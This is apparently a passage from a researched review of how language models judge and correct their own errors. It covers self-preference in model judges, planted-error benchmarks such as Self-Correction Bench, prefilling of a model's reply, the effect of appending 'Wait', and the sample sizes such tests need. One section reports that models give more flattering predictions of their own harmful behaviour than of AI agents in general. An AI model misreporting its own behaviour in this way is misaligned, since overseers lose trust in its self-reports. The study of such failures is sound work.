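| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 77% | 8.53 | 7.37–9.87 |
| Lingshu-7B | 67% | 2.32 | 2.06–2.62 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 92% | 4.36 | 3.63–5.25 |

If a judge would approve 50% of comparable errors by other models, an odds ratio of 2.32 means that it approves 70% of its own errors, and an odds ratio of 8.53 means that it approves about 90%. HuatuoGPT-Vision approved the largest share of its own errors, but MedGemma had by far the largest odds ratio.

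### Why shared ignorance looks like favouritism

A model can be worse at detecting its own errors than those of other models without favouring its own answers. It got every question in its own set of errors wrong, while the other models' errors include questions that it can answer. If it misreads a scan the same way when answering and when checking, it will approve the mistake, whichever model made it.

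Jin and colleagues tested how often errors persisted when the models answered again without seeing their first answers. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. The researchers also scored the new answers separately against the reference answers. Of 1,503 questions that the models had first got wrong, the models answered only 8.3% correctly on the new attempt, repeated the error on 75.7%, and made a different error or gave an unclear answer on the other 16.0%.

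This persistence is enough to produce a large odds ratio. A judge could solve each question again and approve any answer that matches its new one. If it repeats its own errors 79% of the time and matches another model's errors an assumed 40% of the time, its odds of approving an error are 3.76 for its own and 0.67 for the other model's. The odds ratio is 5.6, well within the range that Jin and colleagues found, even though the judge's decisions don't depend on who wrote the answer.

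Their regression includes a term for each combination of judge and question, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. Jin and colleagues suggest shared blind spots and answer style as possible explanations for the effect, but do not claim to know the cause. A tester could get closer to the cause by comparing only questions that both models got wrong, or by showing a judge the same error attributed to two different speakers, which keeps the difficulty constant.

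The researchers also checked whether models favour their own right answers, using 1,200 answers, half of them right. On average, the judges approved their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own right answers 10.5 points more often than other models' right answers. So a large part of the effect is not specific to errors. A judge might approve more of its own right answers because it favours its own work, or because it solves the question again and reaches the same answer.

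Jin and colleagues conclude from the remaining difference of 7.1 points that the preference is stronger for errors. The evidence for this is weak. Each model judged only 100 of its own wrong answers, and Gemma's difference was 26.0 points, while the other five averaged 3.3. When the researchers compared odds instead of percentage points, no single model had a statistically significant difference, and four of the six had a slightly weaker preference for errors.

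### What happens when the model acts on its verdicts

A model that approves its own errors gains little from checking repeatedly. In another experiment, Jin and colleagues ran each model for five rounds. In each round, the model judged the current answer in a fresh context, and its verdict and explanation were added to the prompt for the next attempt. Depending on the dataset, between 66.9% and 96.0% of the answers that were wrong at the start were still wrong at the end and had the model's approval. Only 1.5% to 5.9% had become right.

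Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, so the loop changed more correct answers to incorrect ones than the reverse. The prompt for a new attempt always asked for "a corrected answer", and this wording may have contributed to the drop.

The researchers tried to improve the check by telling the model to solve the question again and compare the results, but this made it worse, and the model approved about 90% of wrong answers. When they replaced the image with the most similar one in the dataset, the models still approved 74.3% of the wrong answers they had approved before, and 79.6% of the right ones. The replacement may sometimes have shown the same abnormality, but the small gap between these rates suggests that the verdicts depended only weakly on the evidence that made an answer right or wrong.

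MirageCheck turns the check into a narrower question. The model answers again without seeing its first answer. If the two answers conflict, the model writes a question about the visual detail that would decide between them, without revealing either answer. It then answers that question from the image in a fresh context. Finally, it sees this observation alongside the two answers, without knowing which came first, and picks the one that the observation supports.

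MirageCheck cut the share of wrong answers approved to 39.5% and raised balanced accuracy to 61.2%. These figures imply that the models now rejected about 38% of their right answers, compared with less than 20% before. Much of the improvement in detection therefore came from rejecting more answers overall, right and wrong. The method also needs about nine model calls per answer. In the five-round loop, it kept accuracy at 41.3%, preventing the decline but hardly improving on the first answers.

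### Earlier comparisons

In *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) had PaLM 2 models of several sizes judge each other's answers to maths problems, programming tasks and questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Their benchmark is called CriticBench, as is a later one.

On maths, larger models were better at judging their own answers. On TruthfulQA, models of every size did about as well as random guessing. Luo and colleagues suggest that a second check can reveal a slip in a calculation, but not a myth that the model still rates as true. Code was hard for every model to judge. The largest PaLM 2 model, which could not run the programs, judged only 54.1% of them correctly.

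Larger models were generally good at judging smaller models' answers, probably because smaller models make more obvious mistakes. A tester therefore can't simply compare how well a model judges its own answers with how well it judges other models' answers. The scores also combine right and wrong answers, so they don't measure the own-error effect as defined here.

The errors in CriticBench were natural but heavily filtered. Luo and colleagues started with 780,000 answers and kept about 3,000. Where possible, they picked the wrong answer that a model gave most often, and questions with about as many right answers as wrong ones. These choices make the test better at separating strong judges from weak ones, but the scores therefore do not estimate how many of a model's everyday errors it would catch.

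He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, tested how well three early reasoning models found errors in their own and each other's reasoning. Their benchmark, DeltaBench, has 1,236 long pieces of reasoning in which people with postgraduate degrees marked the faulty sections. A model acting as judge had to identify all the faulty sections, and its F1 score combined its detection rate with its precision. All three models scored lower on their own reasoning than on the others'. The drop was largest for DeepSeek-R1, at 36%.

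He and colleagues did not adjust this apparently strong own-error effect for how hard each model's errors were to find, and their data suggest that difficulty mattered. Calculation errors were the easiest type for most judges to recognize. They made up 17.9% of the errors of QwQ-32B-Preview, one of the other two models, but only 3.1% of DeepSeek-R1's, so DeepSeek-R1 had fewer easy errors to find in its own work. Testing every judge on every model's reasoning would show whether the other judges also did badly on DeepSeek-R1's. All three models date from late 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones have long replaced them.

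A tester can also remove the effect of a model's general leniency by making it choose between answers, because even a model that would approve every answer can pick only one. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had models answer each question several times and then pick the best of their own answers. It compared the score of the chosen answer with that of a randomly selected one.

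The researchers found that in 54 of 56 experiments, a model choosing among its own answers did not do reliably better than picking one at random. With choosing, GPT-4 Turbo's score on GSM8K rose only from 93.6% to 94.3%, and the score of the chat version of Llama 2 70B fell from 42.5% to 36.6%. But choosing can help only when the answers include both right and wrong ones, and a model that is right 93.6% of the time probably produces few such sets, so GPT-4 Turbo's small gain does not show that it chose badly.

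Jiang and colleagues also made the wrong options easier to reject. For trivia questions, they replaced the wrong options with right answers to other questions, and for GSM8K they multiplied or divided the wrong numbers by 100. The models then chose much more accurately. They could compare answers but had trouble rejecting the kind of wrong answers they produced themselves.

A newer experiment gives more reason for optimism that models can detect their own factual errors. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models consistently learned to tell a right answer from a wrong one before they could produce the right answer. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers declined faster than their ability to recognize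 them. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar gap on real facts with moderate coverage, such as old basketball scores.

This suggests that a model may be able to catch an error about something it has only partly learned. But Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers in these tests, and a model's own wrong answer is likely to seem more plausible to it. They also found that checking can fail even when answering succeeds. After they trained the models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer but approved both the new and old answers.

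### Checking in the same conversation or a new one

In ordinary use, people often ask a model to check its work in the conversation where it did the work. The earlier instructions and attempts are then still in view, and they may affect the verdict. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, compared this with opening a new session. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, which then received 150 planted errors. The same model reviewed them under four conditions:

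| Review | F1 score |
|---|---|
| New session, with only the finished work | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 27.1% |
| New session, with the original instructions | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% |

Reviewing in the new session worked significantly better than reviewing twice in the same session. Its advantage over reviewing once in the same session was small and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26).

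The first version of the paper claimed that the new session had a significant advantage over all three alternatives, based on the first of three runs. Song later rechecked the records and excluded one run of the single same-session review. Most of that run's findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they may not have been the model's real output. With that run included, the new session would still have beaten all three alternatives significantly.

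The conditions also differed in language. The model reviewed the Korean work in Korean in the same session but in English in a new one. Song's automatic scoring looked for words in common with Korean descriptions of the errors, which may have lowered the English reviews' scores. The errors were also planted, so the experiment did not directly test for an own-error effect.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models are most lenient towards what they have just written, and that telling a model it is the author does not by itself cause this leniency. A test in a fresh context may therefore overestimate how many errors the same model would catch in the conversation where it made them.

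### Is it self-knowledge?

A model that rightly gives its own answer low confidence may be using information about itself, or it may only be detecting that the question is hard. Predictions can help distinguish the two. A model with special information about itself should predict its own behaviour better than it predicts other models' behaviour, and better than other models predict its behaviour.

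Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning. They measured how often each model behaved in certain ways in different situations and asked it to predict those rates. In one test, a user disagreed with a correct answer, and the researchers measured how often the model gave in for each of many academic subjects. They calculated the correlation between predicted and actual rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

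The models' predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour when they saw only a description of the situation. The correlation rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. But when Blandfort and Pawar asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general", the answers predicted the model's behaviour about equally well, at 0.28. The average of the other models' predictions about themselves correlated more strongly with the model's behaviour, at 0.35.

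Their test of accuracy by subject is the closest to self-critique. A model's predictions of its own accuracy correlated with its actual accuracy at 0.43, while the other models' actual accuracy correlated with it at 0.83. Models mostly find the same subjects hard, so little in the results was specific to any one model. The same problem can affect tests in which a model estimates whether it will get a question right, because it can score well by judging how hard the question is for models in general.

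The larger models Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro predicted their own behaviour about as well as that of smaller models. The correlation was 0.01 lower for their own behaviour without reasoning and 0.03 higher with reasoning. Models consistently gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves, predicting lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

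Blandfort and Pawar tested predictions of rates, which is a different task from judging a single answer. A model may be unable to predict how often it makes arithmetic mistakes and still find one by redoing the sum. It could find the same mistake in another model's work the same way, so this kind of detection does not require self-knowledge. Better evidence of self-knowledge would be a model that detects its own errors more reliably than equally capable judges do. In Jin and colleagues' crossed design, all six models detected their own errors less reliably than the other judges did.

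## Errors planted in the model's own answer

Jin and colleagues' crossed design could not fully separate favouritism from ignorance, because each model made different mistakes. A tester can get around this with a *planted error*, a mistake that the tester writes into the text presented as the model's own answer. The tester also puts the same mistake in a user's message and compares how often the model corrects it in each place.

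Planting also lets testers collect as many errors as they need, even though strong models make few mistakes on easy questions. Testers can choose the type of error, know exactly which step is wrong, and give every model the same set. *ToolCritic* (2025) uses a typical method. It starts with correct dialogues in which an assistant calls software tools, and changes one assistant turn in each, for example by leaving out a required argument. It made 300 dialogues for each type of error, 2,400 in all, and used them to train an error detector.

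### Self-Correction Bench

The best-known test of this kind comes from Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*. It relies on the way chat models process a conversation, which they receive as one long text with markers showing where each turn begins and ends. Normally the model writes everything after the marker that opens its turn. But a tester can write the beginning of that turn, leave out the marker that would end it, and let the model continue. This is called *prefilling*. The test then works as follows:

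1. The tester takes a question, such as "What is the answer of 1 + 1?"
2. The tester starts the model's reply with "The answer is 3."
3. The model continues from there. It can correct the mistake, build on it or end its turn.
4. In a separate conversation, the tester puts the question and the wrong answer together in the user's message, and the model replies.
5. A grader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, checks whether the model reached the right answer.

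Neither version includes an instruction to check anything. In Tsui's example, the model ends its turn immediately when the wrong answer is in its own reply, but when the same words are in the user's message, it replies that this is incorrect and the answer is 2.

The benchmark has three datasets:

| Dataset | Items | Source of the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 ("Self-correct Like I am 5") | 286 | A program gives a wrong answer to a trivial question, such as which letter comes after A |
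| GSM8K-SC | 1,313 | GPT-4.1 rewrites a correct solution to a GSM8K problem so that one step is wrong |
| PRM800K-SC | 448 | A version of GPT-4 got a competition problem wrong |

For GSM8K-SC, Tsui told GPT-4.1 which step to put the error in and whether to misread the problem, plan badly or carry out the plan incorrectly. Gemini then followed the faulty reasoning to check that it led to a wrong answer, and Tsui dropped the six problems where it didn't. The errors in PRM800K-SC are natural, but GPT-4 made them, not the models under test. The main results on both datasets come from replies that stop before the final answer.

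The score compares two correction rates, each being the share of items on which the model ends up with the right answer:

blind spot = 1 − (correction rate when the error is the model's) / (correction rate when the error is the user's)

Suppose a model corrects 80% of the errors in the user's message and 28% of the same errors in its own reply. The ratio is 0.28/0.80 = 0.35, so the blind spot is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65, or 65%. The model fails to correct 65% of the errors we would expect it to correct if it treated its own reply like the user's message. A blind spot of zero means the model corrects both equally often, and a negative one means it corrects its own errors more often.

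Because the score is a ratio, a model that corrected 8% of the user's errors and 2.8% of its own would also have a blind spot of 65%. A model with a smaller blind spot can also be worse at correcting its own errors. On PRM800K-SC, Llama 3.3 70B corrected 35.9% of the user's errors and 24.6% of its own, a blind spot of 31%. DeepSeek V3 corrected nearly twice as many of its own errors, 47.5%, but had a larger blind spot, 39%, because it corrected 77.5% of the user's.

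### The size of the blind spot

Tsui tested 14 open models that answer without long reasoning and found an average blind spot of 64.5%. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own replies, while Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B each corrected one of the 286.

Tsui also tested two Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, had an average blind spot of 41.4%. It was worst on the easiest dataset, where it corrected 99.7% of the user's errors but only 42.7% of its own. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model, averaged 52.6%, ranging from 15.7% on the trivial questions to 78.9% on PRM800K-SC.

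The two versions of the test differ in whether the model needs to respond, as well as in who appears to have made the error. A user's message always calls for a reply, but a model whose own turn already contains "The answer is 3." can stop there. Several models often stopped without writing anything more, which counts as a failure to correct the error. But the gap was even larger on GSM8K-SC, where stopping is less natural because the model has not yet given its final answer. On average, the 14 models corrected 88.1% of errors in the user's message and 18.3% of errors in their own answers.

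An experiment on two small models gives more direct evidence that the speaker's role matters. Tsui found a direction in each model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that tracks conversational role, and shifted the activations along it while the model continued its own reply. A moderate shift raised Llama 3.1 8B's correction rate on GSM8K-SC from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a shift of the same size in a random direction left it at 1.9%. Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 19.0% to 31.4%. Part of the gap therefore comes from how the model represents the speaker, but both rates remained far below those for correcting the user's errors, which were 65.2% and 89.5% respectively.

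### What appending "Wait" does

Tsui then added a single word after the planted error and let the model continue. The table gives average correction rates for the 14 models:

| | SCLI5 | GSM8K-SC | PRM800K-SC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the model's reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| The same, followed by "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
| The same, followed by "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
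| The same, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Error in the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

Adding the word "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. The models received no extra training or new information about the problem, so they must already have been able to correct most of these errors. Tsui concludes that models have this ability but it needs to be activated.

"Wait" also keeps the model from stopping, and it suggests that something is wrong, since people who write "Wait" in the middle of a solution are usually about to correct themselves. Every item in Self-Correction Bench contains an error, so the benchmark can't measure a false alarm rate. A tester would also have to append "Wait" to correct solutions and count how many the model makes wrong, to learn whether the word helps models tell correct solutions from incorrect ones or only makes them more likely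 to reject both.

### The training-data explanation

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples. People who write example answers for training usually write polished ones, which rarely show a mistake being noticed and corrected partway through. The people who rate answers probably prefer polished ones too. A model trained this way sees few examples of correcting itself, though it sees many of correcting someone else.

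In reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, the model tries many solutions and receives a reward when the final answer is right. Some successful attempts contain a mistake and its correction, so training reinforces the correction along with the rest of the attempt.

To test this explanation, Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm", at the start of sentences in eight training datasets. In five ordinary datasets of instructions and answers, at least three quarters of the answers contained none. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the typical answer contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. But in a third, smaller dataset from reasoning models, at least half of the 1,000 answers contained none. The counts also exaggerate the contrast, because they are totals per answer and reasoning models write much longer answers.

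The models' behaviour also fits the explanation. On GSM8K-SC, they produced 179.5% more of these words when the error was in the user's message than when it was in their own answer.

A comparison of two related models is stronger evidence. Tsui planted errors from BIG-Bench Mistake, Tyen and colleagues' collection of faulty puzzle solutions, in the replies of Llama 3.3 70B and of a Llama 70B model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1:

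| Model and puzzle | User's errors corrected | Own errors corrected | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, shuffled objects | 93.1% | 12.7% | 86.4% |
| Llama trained on R1's outputs, shuffled objects | 97.3% | 95.0% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, logical deduction | 69.4% | 37.1% | 46.6% |
| Llama trained on R1's outputs, logical deduction | 90.5% | 69.4% | 23.3% |

The second model learned by imitating written examples, so a model can acquire this behaviour without doing reinforcement learning itself. But it also learned to reason at length from R1's outputs, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the corrections from that of the extra reasoning.

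*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) instead looks for the cause of the blind spot in how the model generates text. It describes the blind spot mathematically, in terms of how a disturbance in the model's internal state at one step carries over to later steps.

### Reasoning models

Tsui found small blind spots in reasoning models, and some were negative. For six models, the results include a version that answers directly and one that reasons first. The table gives the share of planted errors in their own replies that they corrected, averaged over the three datasets:

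| Model | Direct answers | Direct answers with "Wait" | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 57.8% | 91.8% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.4% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.1% | 88.4% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.6% | 79.1% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10.2% | 86.9% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 33.5% | 86.5% | 87.6% |

The four Qwen3 models are particularly informative because each can run with or without reasoning. The same trained model usually overlooks planted errors in one mode and corrects them in the other, so its training must have included enough corrections to teach it the skill, and whether it uses that skill depends on the mode.

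Some reasoning models generate "Wait" on their own. When QwQ-32B, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, corrected an error on GSM8K-SC, it began with "Wait," 72.5% of the time. Other models corrected errors without it, and Gemma 3 27B's corrections most often began with "Let". Most leading models now reason before they answer, so the 64.5% average is a poor predictor of how they would do on this test.

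### Apparently opposite results from altered reasoning

A month before Self-Correction Bench appeared, *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported "robust" self-correction, even in models without special training for reasoning. The researchers also planted errors in the model's own reply. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B then changed one detail, for example replacing a multiplication with a division, and the original model continued from the altered text. The researchers counted how often it still reached the right answer.

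In another condition, Llama 405B wrote the opening as well as altering it, so that all the models continued from the same text. These are the results on GSM8K:

| Model | Nothing altered | Own opening, altered | Llama 405B's opening, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
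| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% |
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% |

"Robust" overstates these results. One small change to the opening lowered the score of every model except R1 by at least 28 percentage points, and the three smallest models rarely recovered.

Silver and colleagues' results differ less from Tsui's than their conclusions do. Two models appear in both experiments. On Tsui's version of GSM8K, Qwen2.5 72B corrected 58.0% of the errors in its own replies, more than the 41.8% that Silver and colleagues found. Llama 3.3 70B corrected 27.5%, less than their 43.1%. Much of the disagreement comes from the different comparisons they made. Tsui compared these rates with the higher rates at which models correct the same error in a user's message, so they look low. Silver and colleagues had no such condition and compared their results with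 earlier experiments, such as those of Huang and colleagues. Models in those experiments often did worse after reviewing their answers, so a recovery rate of 40% looks high by comparison.

The designs also affect the rates. Silver and colleagues altered only the opening of the answer and often cut it off in the middle of a calculation, so the model had to continue the calculation and write most of the solution. Many of their changes also contradicted the question, which the model could still see. In one problem, a carton holds 15 servings of ice cream, but the altered opening gives 20. Nemo 12B then divided by 15 without mentioning the discrepancy. It may have noticed the mistake, or it may have just copied the number from the question.

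In another problem, the right answer is the sum of two people's weights, 125 and 498 pounds. The altered opening puts a minus sign between them. Gemma 2 27B continued with "= 623 pounds", which is the right total but makes the equation false. Silver and colleagues count this as implicit self-correction because the final answer is right, but it is weak evidence that the model detected the error.

Other recoveries were explicit. Llama 3.3 70B continued one altered solution by pointing out that the problem gives an overtime rate of 1.2 times normal pay, not 1.5, and then redid the calculation. To estimate how often models detect a planted error, a tester would have to count explicit recoveries separately from silent ones.

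Relative to their normal accuracy, the models recovered more often on MATH-500, a set of harder competition problems. Qwen2.5 72B reached 54.0% on it but only 15.4% on PRM800K-SC, which also contains competition problems. One likely reason is that Tsui kept only solutions in which GPT-4 had made an error when building PRM800K-SC, which favours hard problems. A model may detect an error in such a solution and still be unable to solve the problem.

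### How planted errors differ from natural ones

A planted error is useful for predicting a model's everyday behaviour only if the model responds to it as it would to a natural one. Tsui tested this by giving three small models their own wrong answers in the user's message, where models usually correct the most errors. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of these answers, depending on the model and dataset. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, corrected 6.4% of its natural errors in mathematics, compared with 89.5% of the planted errors in GSM8K-SC and 57.6% of those in PRM800K-SC.

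Some of the natural errors came from olympiad problems that were probably too hard for these models. Without the two hardest problem sets, the rates in mathematics rose only to between 10.5% and 12.5%.

This result limits what we can learn about natural errors from the blind spot. The measure works best when a model can correct most errors in a user's message, as the 14 models could with the planted ones. But a model is unlikely to make a mistake it can easily correct. Models correct so few natural errors, even in a user's message, that a blind spot could lower the correction rate only slightly. Self-Correction Bench therefore measures whether a model uses knowledge it has, while many natural errors occur because the model lacks the knowledge or has it wrong.

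Wu, Kapur and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a training experiment (*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, 2025). They tried to teach three small models to correct themselves while multiplying four-digit numbers and solving small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the training solutions contained one to four planted errors, each followed by the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The researchers trained the models to write the admission and the correction, but not the error.

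They then tested the models on new planted errors and on natural ones, which came from copies of the same models trained only on correct solutions. Each model saw a solution up to and including the first wrong step, and had to write the admission next. Qwen2.5 recognized 94% of the planted errors in Sudoku but only 8% of the natural ones. In multiplication, Gemma 3 recognized 83% of planted errors and 20% of natural ones. Qwen2.5 recognized 78% of natural errors in multiplication but corrected only 40%, compared with 99% of planted ones.

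For each model, Wu and colleagues took 100 solutions with natural multiplication errors and generated 10,000 candidate planted errors for each wrong step. Between 95% and 99% of the natural errors appeared digit for digit among the candidates, which suggests that the planted errors were not simply of the wrong types.

Wu and colleagues conclude that natural errors depend on their context in a way that planted errors do not. A planted error is a wrong digit picked at random, so it probably differs from the model's own prediction, and the model can detect it by comparing the two. A natural error usually matches the model's prediction, so the same comparison does not reveal it. This would also explain why the models often said they had made a mistake and then wrote the same wrong step again.

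Another problem is that the faulty text in Self-Correction Bench may not read like the tested model's own writing, because GPT-4, GPT-4.1 or a program wrote it. A model that notices this may treat the text as someone else's and correct it more readily, in which case the test would underestimate the blind spot. But unfamiliar text can also make a model less likely to correct errors. In Silver and colleagues' experiment, QwQ recovered from 66.4% of altered openings when it had written the opening and from 24.0% when Llama 405B had. The researchers found that QwQ's habit of re-examining its work depended on the style of the text it was continuing. For the other six models, authorship changed the result by at most 4.2 points.

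Many commercial models don't support prefilling, where the tester writes the start of the model's reply. Silver and colleagues therefore could not test them, and had to leave out some open models whose hosts didn't support prefilling either.

### Planted errors in tool use

Testers can avoid prefilling by planting the error in an earlier, finished step and letting the model take the next one, which suits agents because they work in many steps. *CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) does this with tasks from two existing collections in which a model calls software tools. The researchers first recorded how models went wrong on such tasks, for example by choosing an unsuitable tool, inventing one that doesn't exist, or passing it a wrong value. They then had GPT-4o imitate these mistakes across many more tools and tasks, checked the results by hand, and kept only 18.6%. The benchmark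 has 1,490 basic items and 1,250 harder versions with longer contexts, extra tools, messier requests or worse documentation.

Each item shows a model the first few steps of a task. In some items, the last step shown contains a planted error. The rest have no error, so the benchmark can also detect false alarms. Huang, Fang and colleagues call these "over-reflection" and observed them mainly in weaker models. GPT-4o scored 78.7% on detecting errors, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.6%.

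Models detected errors more easily when the tool returned an error message, as it usually did after a call to a nonexistent tool or one with invalid inputs. A model that reacts to such a message is using outside feedback, so the purest test of self-critique is a *silent error*, in which a call to the wrong tool with valid inputs returns a normal-looking result. Models often ignored silent errors or corrected them without acknowledging them.

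Before building CRITICTOOL, the researchers measured how often models recovered from errors that arose during existing tool-use tests. GPT-4o recovered from 17.4% to 54.4% of them, depending on the test. On CRITICTOOL's planted errors, its corrections scored 86.1% for choosing the right tool and 80.3% for giving it the right inputs. The two measurements differ in several ways, including that CRITICTOOL explicitly has the model look for an error, but the gap is in the same direction as in the results for mathematics.

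CRITICTOOL's overall score is less useful for judging self-critique because half of its weight goes to how models handle outside failures, such as a tool that times out, and only a fifth goes to how they recognize and classify their own errors.

Unlike CRITICTOOL, the newer ReflecTool-Bench compares how a model handles errors presented as its own with how it handles other parties' errors. In *Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) planted user and assistant errors in 968 dialogues involving 88 tools in ten domains. In the "critique" task, a model diagnoses the errors in a dialogue between other parties. In the "self-reflection" task, the dialogue is presented as the model's own, and the model has to detect and repair its earlier mistakes. The benchmark scores detection, classification, correction and explanation separately.

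The researchers tested 12 open and commercial models. The models reliably identified the user's errors but struggled with the assistant's, and they did much worse at self-reflection than at critique. This resembles Tsui's blind spot, in a setting closer to how people use agents. But users and assistants make different kinds of mistakes in such dialogues, so the assistant's may be harder to spot no matter who judges them. The drop from critique to self-reflection is better evidence of a blind spot, but only if it also appears in the detection scores alone, because only self-reflection requires the model to repair the error.

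## Why small item sets give unreliable results

A test of natural errors measures detection only on the answers the model got wrong, so its sample size is the number of errors, not the number of questions. A model that answers 100 questions with 90% accuracy makes 10 errors. If it detects six of them, its measured detection rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 83%, so the true rate may be well below half or well above it. (Intervals calculated this way should contain the true rate in 95% of repeated tests.)

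The repair rate has an even smaller sample, because only detected errors count towards it. If the model repairs three of those six errors, the interval is 19% to 81%. The false alarm rate is much easier to measure, since right answers are plentiful. In the earlier example, a model detects 60 of its 100 errors and rejects 90 of its 900 right answers. The interval is 50% to 69% for the detection rate and 8% to 12% for the false alarm rate, so nearly all the uncertainty in its balanced accuracy comes from the detection rate.

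A benchmark with hundreds of items can still measure error detection on very few of them, because only the items a model gets wrong count. In Cacioli's Metacognitive Monitoring Battery, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave two wrong answers when comparing numbers and withdrew both, which gives a detection rate of 100% with a confidence interval of 34% to 100%.

### How many questions a test needs

To estimate a detection rate *p* to within a margin *m*, a tester needs about

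errors needed = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

The number is largest when *p* is 50%, so a tester who doesn't know the rate in advance should plan for that. A margin of five percentage points then takes 384 errors. The number of questions follows from the model's accuracy:

questions needed = errors needed / (1 − accuracy)

| Model's accuracy | Errors in 1,000 questions | Questions for a margin of 10 points (96 errors) | Questions for a margin of 5 points (384 errors) |
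|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 480 | 1,920 |
| 90% | 100 | 960 | 3,840 |
| 95% | 50 | 1,920 | 7,680 |
| 98% | 20 | 4,800 | 19,200 |
| 99% | 10 | 9,600 | 38,400 |

Comparing two models takes more errors than measuring one. Suppose one model detects 60% of its errors and the other 70%. To have an 80% chance of finding this difference (the test's *power*), with the usual 5% risk of a false positive, a tester needs about 356 errors from each model. That means 7,120 questions for a model with 95% accuracy and 17,800 for one with 98%. With only 10 errors from each, the worse model would score higher in about a quarter of tests.

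Ranking many models requires still more data, because every pair is another opportunity for a chance difference. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the published accuracy of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. After a correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, each between 0.8 and 1.3 points, were not statistically significant. Chandrahas had only overall scores, and an analysis of the individual questions might have confirmed some of these gaps. Ranking nine models by detection rate would involve just as many pairs but far fewer questions, because detection rate is measured only on a model's errors, and a model with 90% accuracy would make only about 1,400 errors on MMLU.

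### Better models make the problem worse

A benchmark can have hundreds of questions and still produce too few errors to measure self-critique reliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), from Google DeepMind, uses everyday questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It measures how reliably models answer, not whether they notice their mistakes. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the 544 prompts correctly on a single attempt, so a self-critique test built on one run would have only 11 to 22 errors per model. If a model detected 13 of 22 errors, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would be 39% to 77%.

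The researchers wrote new starting questions and kept only those that at least one of five named models got wrong in four attempts. Without this filter for difficulty, the error count would probably have been even lower. Most errors were also of one kind, with 73% of wrong answers across the benchmark involving visual perception. If that share holds for the top five models, each made only about three to six other errors.

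Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that Google DeepMind's three-week public contest offers $50,000 in prizes for tasks that frontier models still get wrong.

A tester can also get more errors by choosing harder questions. At 50% accuracy, 768 questions yield the 384 errors needed for a five-point margin. But the detection rate then applies to hard questions, where a model more often lacks the knowledge needed to recognise its mistake. It may be a poor guide to how well the model detects slips on easy questions, which a user is less likely to double-check.

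### Why repeated answers add little

Asking the same questions many times gives the tester more verdicts without new questions, but those verdicts are not independent. For example, if a model gets 10 questions wrong, the tester can collect 20 wrong answers to each and have the model judge all 200. A model that approves one wrong answer will often approve another wrong answer to the same question, especially if it made the same mistake in both, as the models in Jin and colleagues' experiment usually did.

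Statisticians call such groups of related observations *clusters*. For *m* questions with *k* wrong answers each, the number of independent errors that would give the same precision is

effective error count = *mk* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

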